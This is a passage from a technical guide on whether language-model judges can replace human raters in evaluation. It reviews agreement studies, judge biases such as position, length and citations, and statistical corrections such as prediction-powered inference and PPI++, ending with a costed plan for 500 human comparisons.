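Hartmann argues that these prices understate the true cost, because AI companies sell their services at a loss and the prices leave out environmental damage. Replacing people with models can also let problems in the instructions go unnoticed. Hartmann's guidelines classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, which conflicted with another rule in the guidelines. The best models followed the guidelines as written, but many people departed from them, and comments from these people led Hartmann to revise the categories.

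A cheap model judge may also apply a different standard than people do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people marked about 20% of a user's personal attributes as relevant to a given prompt, while model judges marked 40% to 60%. Researchers can find such a gap only by collecting human labels, and as Unell and colleagues point out, this brings back the expense the judge was meant to avoid. Paying an oncologist $500 an hour to check 200 comparisons, at half an hour each, would cost $50,000.

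## Can a model judge take a human rater's place?

Researchers who use a model judge to avoid paying expert raters, such as oncologists, often cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another. How well this finding holds depends on how one counts ties and which models wrote the answers.

### Where the claim comes from

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

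The researchers recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and paid them about $1 a question. Each rater compared answers to at least 20 questions and could call a tie, though the researchers asked them to do so sparingly. The raters cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. If it picked the same answer both times, that answer won. Otherwise, the researchers recorded a tie.

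The table shows how often different judges agreed on the answers to the first part of each question.

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% | 85% |
| A person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

The best-known figures, which exclude ties, are 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters and 81% agreement among human raters. But Claude-v1 also reached 85% without ties, although its agreement was far lower than GPT-4's when ties were included. If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places, the result counts as a tie, so excluding ties removes the pairs on which the judge was unreliable. Claude-v1 and the human rater both chose a winner in only 48% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

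With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes for the first answers, while people agreed with one another on 63%. For the follow-ups, the figures were 66% and 67%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and given the number of votes, even GPT-4's four-point lead without ties could be. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but not that it agreed with them more often.

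Average agreement also depends on which models a study includes. As the gap between two models' win rates widened, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. For two versions of a leading model, agreement is probably closer to 70%.

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But the choice-blindness experiment found that people sometimes defend an answer they had rejected, so a rater's willingness to switch doesn't show that GPT-4 was right.

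### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could agree with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other, so agreement between raters isn't an upper limit on a judge's score. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people.

It is fairer to compare both the judge and a person with the majority. GPT-4 agreed with the majority less often than a person did, at 67% against 81% with ties included and 85% against 90% without. The real gap is probably smaller, because each person's own vote seems to have counted towards the majority.

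Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement, also puts GPT-4 behind human raters. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculated it for the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes. It was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between people and GPT-4. A newer open model, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.426.

Casu and colleagues measured the agreement of people and six recent model judges with the weighted κ that gives partial credit for ties. Their five raters scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against one another, and the judges scored between 0.21 and 0.32 against the raters. The best judge was within the human range but below the human average of 0.34. When a judge and a person both chose a winner, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time, well below the 85% on MT-Bench, probably because the six models that wrote the answers were closer in quality. The study used only 20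 prompts, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

### Position, length, citations and self-preference

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked model judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, and in nearly all the others it chose whichever answer came first. Position matters less when the answers differ more in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 99% of the time.

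In a test for length bias, 23 lists were padded with reworded copies of their own entries. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Newer judges still have such biases. Casu and colleagues tested their six judges on nine influences, including position, length and a made-up claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. The judges kept their verdict 74% to 88% of the time on average when one of these influences was introduced, and 81% to 97% of the time when they judged an identical pair again. The biases therefore lowered consistency by only about six to nine percentage points. This figure is rough because one of the nine tests inserted faulty reasoning into the better answer, and there the judge was supposed to change its verdict.

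Some individual biases are much larger. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* gave judges two versions of the same answer, one with source labels and citations added. The content was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Extra length did not explain the whole effect, and source labels alone had one of the strongest effects.

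Telling a judge to ignore citations stops it from rewarding them, but can also make it miss real differences between answers. The researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Judges with strict instructions called ties on some of these pairs. Judges did better when one call to the model removed the citations and a second call compared what was left. They then chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, but this took twice as many calls.

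The reasoning in an answer can also mislead a model judge. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 tests, including some questions it could solve on its own. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then showed it that solution while it judged, the number of failures fell from 14 to three.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because those answers may be better. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to draw a conclusion. Casu and colleagues instead compared each judge's score for its own answer with the average score from the other five judges. They found self-preference in both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which produce text in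 blocks. This method shows that a judge scores its own answers higher than other models do, but those models may also be biased. Researchers can avoid the problem by not using a model to judge comparisons that include its own answers.

### Asking the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges on MT-Bench three times each, with the same prompts and settings. Agreement between a judge's runs was low, with an α of 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases, so two of its runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average.

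Casu and colleagues' judges were much more consistent, but the two studies used different models and questions, and Casu and colleagues' repeat test did not let the judge declare a tie. Consistency also depends on the subject. In the repeat test, the three most consistent judges repeated their verdicts 98% or 99% of the time on maths and science, and 91% to 97% of the time on open-ended prompts. For comparison, the ten people who judged answers to their own questions twice, three days apart, repeated their verdicts 68% of the time.

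A judge's inconsistency comes largely from sampling, the random element in how a model chooses its words. Researchers can turn sampling off or run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried both on a different task, deciding whether a summary is factually consistent with its source:

| Judge | Average single run | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
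| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

They conclude that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking a majority vote produces clearer gains, of one to two and a half points.

### Nine judges, two votes

If different models made different mistakes, a panel of them would be much more accurate than any one member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, language inference, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

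To work out how much information the panel provided, Kohli measured how far each pair of judges made mistakes on the same items. This correlation, φ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would be worth as much is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. More judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On two other language-inference datasets, the nine judges were worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes. The equivalent figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across all three datasets. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the panel was worth about 2.0 votes.

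The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had made their mistakes independently. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

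The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the main dataset (71.8%) and better on the other two. But Kohli identified the best judge by checking the answers, and it was not the same model every time, so a researcher without an answer key wouldn't know which judge to pick. The average judge was right about 67.5% of the time on the main dataset, so a panel is still a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad one.

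Some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable minority readings that all nine judges chose, since a third of the items came from those on which people were most divided. Still, agreement among all the model judges is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent raters would be.

### Single items or the order of models?

A judge can often be wrong about individual pairs and still put models in the right order. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 55% of prompts, and a judge matches them on 70% of prompts, with its mistakes spread at random. Model A's win rate according to the judge is then:

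0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.52

Model A still comes first, although detecting a 52% win rate takes about six times as many comparisons as detecting 55%.

Suppose another judge matches people on 90% of prompts, but all its mistakes favour model B, perhaps because B adds citations. Model A's win rate falls to 45%, so B comes first. The second judge is much better on single prompts, but it ranks the models in the wrong order however many prompts the researchers add.

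Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that a judge's accuracy on single items did not always reflect how well it ranked models, and that the judges' rankings got much worse when the models were close in quality. This helps explain how the simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm* could match the human majority on only 65% of items and still rank 11 systems almost as people did.

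| Use | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to show a user | Single items |
| Labelling pairs to train a reward model | Single items, although random mistakes do less harm than one-sided ones |
| Publishing a leaderboard | The order of the models |
| Checking whether a new version beats the old one | The order of two close models |
| Predicting where people will disagree | The spread of votes on each item |

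Researchers who need to rank models should compare the judge's win rates with human win rates, especially for closely matched models, because a high match rate on single items doesn't guarantee that the judge will rank the models as humans do.

### How the Alt-Test and the AltRA-Test work

In 2025, Nitay Calderon and colleagues published the Alt-Test, a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater in judging single items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater does, after subtracting an allowance from the omitted rater's score. The allowance is 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters.

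The Alt-Test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which rules out much of the data that researchers collect. The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, uses only the set of labels on each item and ignores who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original.
2. Pick three human labels at random for each item and calculate α.
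3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate α again.
4. Check whether α has fallen by more than the allowed margin, which is 0.1 × (1 − human α).
5. Repeat all this several hundred times. The model passes if the fall stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin grows as human agreement falls. For the MultiPref dataset, human α is 0.28, so the margin is 0.072 and the mixed α must stay above about 0.21. With the default prompt, labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised α to 0.33 on average, while labels from Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

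The margin allows slightly more raw disagreement than it appears to, because replacing one of three labels changes two of the three pairs. If the model uses each verdict as often as people do, a 10% rise in the panel's average disagreement lets the model disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with one another. For example, if two people disagree on 28% of items, the model could disagree with a person on about 32%.

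Omar and colleagues tried the test on simulated data in which they knew the right labels. With four possible labels and 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed. With only two possible labels, as when a rater must choose between two answers, 82% of the better models passed even with 200 items. Researchers who collect forced choices should therefore plan for a larger sample.

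The Alt-Test and the AltRA-Test agreed in 68 of 94 cases on real data. They passed a similar number of models overall, but sometimes disagreed sharply on individual datasets. On a dataset about irony, the AltRA-Test passed nine models and the Alt-Test passed none. On a dataset about chatbot safety, the AltRA-Test passed four and the Alt-Test passed nine. These datasets have no correct labels, so we can't tell which test was right.

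### Which judges pass?

Omar and colleagues ran the AltRA-Test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 300 items from each dataset. Some models couldn't handle every kind of material, so the test covered 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which has the model reason before answering, the model passed in 71 of them (35%). In 49 of those 71, the model's label raised the panel's agreement.

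Counting a judge as passing if any of up to five ways of prompting it worked raised the total to 95 (47%). By this count, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. These figures somewhat overstate the judges' performance, because a judge with several attempts is more likely to pass by luck. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

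Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed when guessing the star rating of a restaurant review, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer sounded. High agreement between people did not guarantee a pass. For loneliness, people's α was 0.90, but it fell to 0.70 or lower when any judge's label was included.

On one dataset of small photographs, the researchers could check the verdicts against known labels. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tried, nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did.

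Most judges that passed with 300 items would also have passed with 70 to 150 (median 111). A test with 100 items and three raters takes 300 human judgements, so it costs little compared with labelling a whole dataset by hand. But only one of the 20 datasets, MultiPref, consists of human comparisons between two written answers, so the overall pass rate is weak evidence of how well models can replace people in ranking answers.

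### When people barely agree

Even a useless judge can pass if human α is close to zero. For the dataset of generated videos, human α was 0.04 and the margin was 0.096, so α could fall below zero without the drop exceeding the margin. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human α was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of trials when human α was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05.

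The random judge passes because the human raters are nearly random themselves, so replacing one of them with it changes little. The verdict is correct in that sense, but it doesn't make the labels useful. Omar and colleagues require a human α of at least 0.2, which is somewhat above the level at which random judges start to pass.

Five of the 20 datasets fall below that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on at least three of the other 15, so at least four of its 16 passes came from these five, where a pass means little. When people agree this poorly, researchers should first find out why and try clearer instructions or better-chosen raters.

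### Who does a passing judge agree with?

The AltRA-Test compares a judge with a rater drawn at random from the whole group, so larger subgroups count for more. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters who disagreed about the right labels. A judge that followed the larger group could pass even if it made somewhat more random errors than the raters, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the raters.

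Real data show a milder version of this. In the chatbot safety dataset, 123 people judged the same conversations, and the researchers divided them into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and ethnicity. Four models passed when the test used everyone's labels, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and a model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx raters think. It does show that a model can pass on everyone's labels and still fail in a subgroup.

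Researchers can run the test separately for a particular group of raters if every item has at least three labels from that group. A stricter version, meant to preserve the variety of opinion, also fails a judge that raises agreement too much. This version needs many more items. In simulations with 300 items, it passed only about half of the judges that were exactly as accurate as people.

Like any check against human labels, the AltRA-Test can also penalise a judge for catching mistakes that most raters miss, such as the wrong statute in the lease example.

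## How far can model judgements reduce the number of human rankings needed?

A study can use both human raters and a model judge. The judge compares every pair of answers, people compare a random subset, and the researchers use that subset to measure and remove the judge's average error. This approach takes its name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

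Write y for a human verdict and ŷ for the judge's, each equal to 1 if it favours model A and 0 if it favours model B. The corrected win rate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷ + (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)

The first sum covers the N items that only the judge has compared, and the second covers the n items that both the judge and a person have compared.

Suppose a team has 5,000 prompts and picks 200 at random for people to judge. The verdicts on those 200 are:

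| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose A | 97 | 7 | 104 |
| Person chose B | 23 | 73 | 96 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge agreed with people on 85% of these items, but it chose A 60% of the time, compared with 52% for people. On the other 4,800 prompts, the judge chose A 58% of the time. Subtracting the eight-point difference between the judge and people gives a corrected win rate of 50%. This is lower than the 52% from the human votes alone because the judge's verdicts suggest that the random 200 suited model A slightly better than the rest did. The correction reduces the margin of error from 6.9 points to 5.4.

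The correction makes the result an estimate of what people would have chosen, so it also removes the benefit of the judge catching mistakes that the raters missed.

A poor judge can make this basic version less precise than human votes alone. When verdicts are balanced and the judge has no average error, the variance of y − ŷ is the share of items on which judge and person disagree. The variance of y is 0.25, so the judge reduces precision whenever agreement is below 75%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes such cases from other fields. In an analysis of deforestation with a weak prediction model, detecting an effect took 40 labels with the method and 35 without it. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled examples, it took 869 labels with the method and 652 without it.

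A later version, PPI++, solves this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

θ̂ = mean human verdict + λ × (judge's mean elsewhere − judge's mean on the human-judged items)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic version. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives a win rate of 50.6% and a margin of 5.0 points.

### The largest possible saving

If the judge can compare an unlimited number of pairs, researchers know its overall win rate exactly, and the only uncertainty comes from the n human-judged items. The variance of the estimate is then:

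[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ) + λ² Var(ŷ)] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ), which leaves Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the human and model verdicts. The n human comparisons therefore give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human comparisons without the model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can achieve a lower variance if each verdict takes one of two values, the human-judged items are a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts.

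When verdicts are balanced and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the judge agrees with people.

| Agreement | ρ | Largest factor, 1/(1 − ρ²) | Human comparisons that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.19 | 840 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

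The six recent judges that Casu and colleagues tested agreed with people 69% to 75% of the time when both picked a winner. By this formula, using these judges would make each human comparison count for at most 1.2 to 1.3 comparisons.

Model judgements save fewer human rankings when the number of items is limited. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of human labels as n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)), where N is now the total number of items. At 85% agreement, 500 human comparisons out of 5,000 items are equivalent to about 894, compared with 980 if the supply of items were unlimited.

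### High agreement doesn't secure the right order

Without human labels to correct it, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's win rate by up to 15 points, and its errors for two models can go in opposite directions. If A beats a common opponent on 70% of prompts and B does so on 45%, the judge's estimates could be 55% for A and 60% for B. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement guarantees the right order only when the gap between two models is larger than 2(1 − a), where a is the agreement rate. This threshold is 30 points at 85% agreement and still two points at 99%.

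This is a worst case, but the error can easily lower the scores of the best models. If a model gets every question right that the judge does, and some others too, each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and counts as a mistake, so the better such a model is, the lower its score. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key changed the order of the top ten models a great deal.

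High agreement can make a false finding more likely. In Arawjo's simulations of graded scores, tests run directly on the judge's scores produced the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect", with a weighted κ of 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because even a small one-sided error looks significant when the scores have little random noise. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher κ reduced the risk, but tests using a strongly biased judge with a κ of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

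A random sample of human comparisons removes this problem, but only for the models it includes. A judge's error can differ between models, so each new model needs its own human comparisons.

### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues were most interested in new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge's agreement with the reference standard is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score (the share of its answers that are good), ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

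The reason is that agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all the answers are good. Suppose a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, and a judge assesses 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. If it misses five bad answers and rejects five good ones, the factor is only 1.25. A judge that rejected ten answers at random would still be correct about 82 times, and its errors would cancel out on average, but it would save no human rankings.

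This limit applies only when the judge is no more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to a factor of four. That can happen when the judge is the stronger model, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. A judge that gives probabilities instead of a yes or no also saves somewhat more, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with such judges.

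In their experiments, the factor was usually below two, even when the judge was stronger than the model it judged. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't rule out larger savings from current judges on tasks with a clear right answer.

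The condition also doesn't hold for two closely matched models, because the better one wins barely more than half of the comparisons and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. With balanced verdicts and 90% agreement, the factor could be 2.78. For close comparisons, the raters set the tighter limit.

### When people disagree with one another

Even a perfect judge cannot predict which of two reasonable people will happen to judge a prompt. Suppose a judge knew exactly what share of people prefer each answer. It could remove the variance between items, but not the variance between raters of the same item. By the earlier formula for the raters' variance, with h as the raw agreement between two people, the largest possible factor when the win rate is near 50% is:

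0.25 / ((1 − h)/2) = 1 / (2(1 − h))

If two people agree 72% of the time, a model judge can reduce the number of human comparisons needed by a factor of at most 1.79. The limit is 1.25 at 60% agreement and 2.5 at 80%. So for ordinary preference data, no judge can do much better than halve the number of human comparisons, however capable it becomes. The limit doesn't apply when a right answer exists and the reference standard comes from experts who can reliably find it.

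Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, reached a related conclusion about voting sites. If human preferences are at all random, a site that shows a pair of models to people less and less often can no longer estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision, however good the model judge is.

### Sending people the items the judge predicts worst

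A random sample can still include some kinds of item more often than others for human rating. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as two-stage sampling. The judge first rates every item, and researchers then set the probability that each item goes to a person. They weight each human rating by the inverse of that probability so that oversampled items don't distort the result.

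Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings, and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more model ratings helps less and less, and the study will always need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings. If ρ² turns out to be 0.5, the 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings together give the precision of only about 126 human ratings, so a study planned around 0.7 would be much too small.

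Kim also considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, where the judge predicts human ratings well in one (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (ρ² = 0.3). The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings needs 94, with people rating 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of the ratings in the group where they help least. By the same formula, sampling both groups at an equal rate would take about 101 ratings, so the best allocation saves only seven. In Kim's broader comparison, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge was very good on one group and nearly useless on the other, but barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

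### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that medical researchers developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. It needs two numbers from the human-judged items: how often the judge chooses A when people do (q₁), and how often it chooses B when people do (q₀). If the judge's overall win rate for A is p, the corrected rate is:

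θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the 200-item example, q₁ is 97/104 and q₀ is 73/96, so a p of 58% becomes 49.1%.

This method needs a more accurate judge than PPI++ does. When verdicts are balanced and the judge errs equally in both directions, it beats using the human votes alone only if the judge agrees with them more than about 85.4% of the time. At 85% agreement, PPI++ would already nearly double the value of each vote. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the old model Alpaca-13B, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

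The error-rate method has the advantage of letting researchers reuse old human labels. Suppose a team labelled one set of comparisons in January and wants to use it to correct a judge's verdicts on each new version of its model. The judge's average error changes as the new versions win more often, so prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer. The error-rate method remains correct if q₁ and q₀ stay the same, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations. But if the judge is biased towards long answers and a new version writes longer ones, the judge's error rates will change.

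### Cases where the judge added little

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, had GPT-5.2 judge 5,360 decided votes from Chatbot Arena that involved a version of GPT-4. The judge agreed with 72% of the votes. That version of GPT-4 had won 76% of the comparisons, so always picking it would have matched more votes than the judge did. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes was only 0.18, so 100 human votes combined with the verdicts give about the same precision as 103 human votes alone. In simulated studies with 100 to 500 human votes, PPI++ improved the estimate only marginally.

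Xu and Sun did much better by using only part of the judge's output. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the prompt and the answers, whether the judge would agree with the voter, and ignored the judge where it probably wouldn't. The estimate stays unbiased because they applied the same classifier to items with and without human votes. A team starting without any human votes would also need to collect some to train the classifier.

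*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) added 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o mini to 200 human-labelled answers from a question-answering system. The aim was to estimate how often the system behaved properly, by answering correctly when its search had found the facts and declining when it hadn't. The width of the interval fell from 9.4 points to 8.0, but the average error hardly changed (1.74 points before and 1.70 after). GPT-4o mini had accepted 43% of this system's wrong answers, so a better judge might have helped more.

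More model verdicts also cannot reveal how much of a judge's preference for longer answers is bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong preference for length and a real difference in quality can explain the same comparisons equally well. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which explanation was right. To find out, researchers need either some trusted labels or a different design, such as presenting the same content at two lengths.

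### Small samples

In theory, PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone, but this guarantee is for large samples. Researchers have to estimate the weight λ from the same few human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the method still relies on that small sample even when model verdicts are unlimited.

Arawjo adjusted how PPI++ sets λ to make it steadier, then ran about 3.7 million simulated trials of nine common significance tests. With randomly chosen human labels, false positives stayed close to the intended 5%. The judge was clearly useful when ρ² was at least 0.4, where each human label gave about as much information as 1.5 labels without the judge. It was not worth using when ρ² was below 0.2. For balanced verdicts, these thresholds correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

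Researchers should also avoid improving the judge's prompt with the labels that will later correct it. Even informal changes made after looking at disagreements fit the judge to those items, so its error looks smaller on them than it is elsewhere. The same applies to statistical adjustments. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, for example, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a small set of human labels to convert a judge's verdicts into better estimates of how likely people are to prefer each answer. This can raise ρ, but the later correction then needs separate labels.

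### Ranking many models

In 2024, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues extended the method to leaderboards in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*. They used a few human votes and many verdicts from a model judge to give each of 12 models a range of possible ranks. Ranges based on the judge alone were often inconsistent with the ranking from human votes, even with thousands of comparisons.

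Sargent and colleagues study sites that use earlier votes to choose which models to show next. They weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of choosing that pair, since otherwise the pairs shown most often would have too much influence. In a test with ten models, 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had compared, adding the judge narrowed the confidence intervals by 19%, about as much as having one and a half times as many votes would. In a separate test, the site chose which models to show with the aim of finding the best one. It identified that model with confidence in 52% of trials without the judge and 74% with it.

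These gains are probably larger than they would be on a real site. The "human" votes came from a reward model, which always produces the same result for the same pair of answers, so the simulation left out disagreement between raters.

### A plan for 500 human comparisons

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its model beats the old one and can afford 500 human comparisons. Those comparisons alone give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points and a 90% chance of detecting an improvement if the new version's true win rate is 57.3%. Adding a model's judgements could reduce the margin of error and make smaller improvements detectable.

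1. Draw 5,100 prompts from real use, have both versions answer them, and set aside 100 at random as a pilot.
2. Have people compare the pilot answers, one rater per prompt. Use the results to write the judge's prompt and estimate ρ². The estimate will be rough, since an observed agreement of 80% could mean anything from 72% to 88%.
3. If the pilot suggests that ρ² is below 0.2, drop the judge and spend the other 400 comparisons on new prompts. The pilot votes still count, because the team chose those prompts at random too.
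4. Otherwise, fix the judge's prompt and have it compare the other 5,000 pairs in both orders.
5. Choose 400 of those 5,000 at random, without looking at the judge's verdicts. Spread them over as many raters as possible, with one rater per prompt.
6. Calculate the corrected win rate with PPI++, and publish it next to the result from human votes alone, with ρ² and the exact version and prompt of the judge.

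The table shows what the 400 comparisons would be worth if the verdicts were balanced.

| Judge's agreement with people | Effective human comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 469 | 4.5 points |
| 75% | 519 | 4.3 points |
| 80% | 598 | 4.0 points |
| 85% | 728 | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 973 | 3.1 points |

At 70% agreement, the team would do better to use all 500 human votes without the judge. At 85%, it could detect a win rate as low as 56.0%, rather than 57.3%. The agreement levels in the last two rows are possible only if raters agree with each other on at least 75% and 82% of pairs, respectively, which is more agreement than most studies find.

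Whether the improvement is worth paying for depends on how much the raters cost. By the earlier estimates, a crowdworker's comparison of short answers costs about $1.60, including fees and discarded work, and 5,000 model comparisons cost about $280 without reasoning or $3,600 with it. The judge without reasoning costs as much as about 170 extra human comparisons, and at 85% agreement it adds the equivalent of 228. The judge with reasoning costs as much as about 2,200, so the team would do better to hire more crowdworkers. If each comparison takes an expert half an hour and costs about $80, even the judge with reasoning is worth its cost at 80% agreement.

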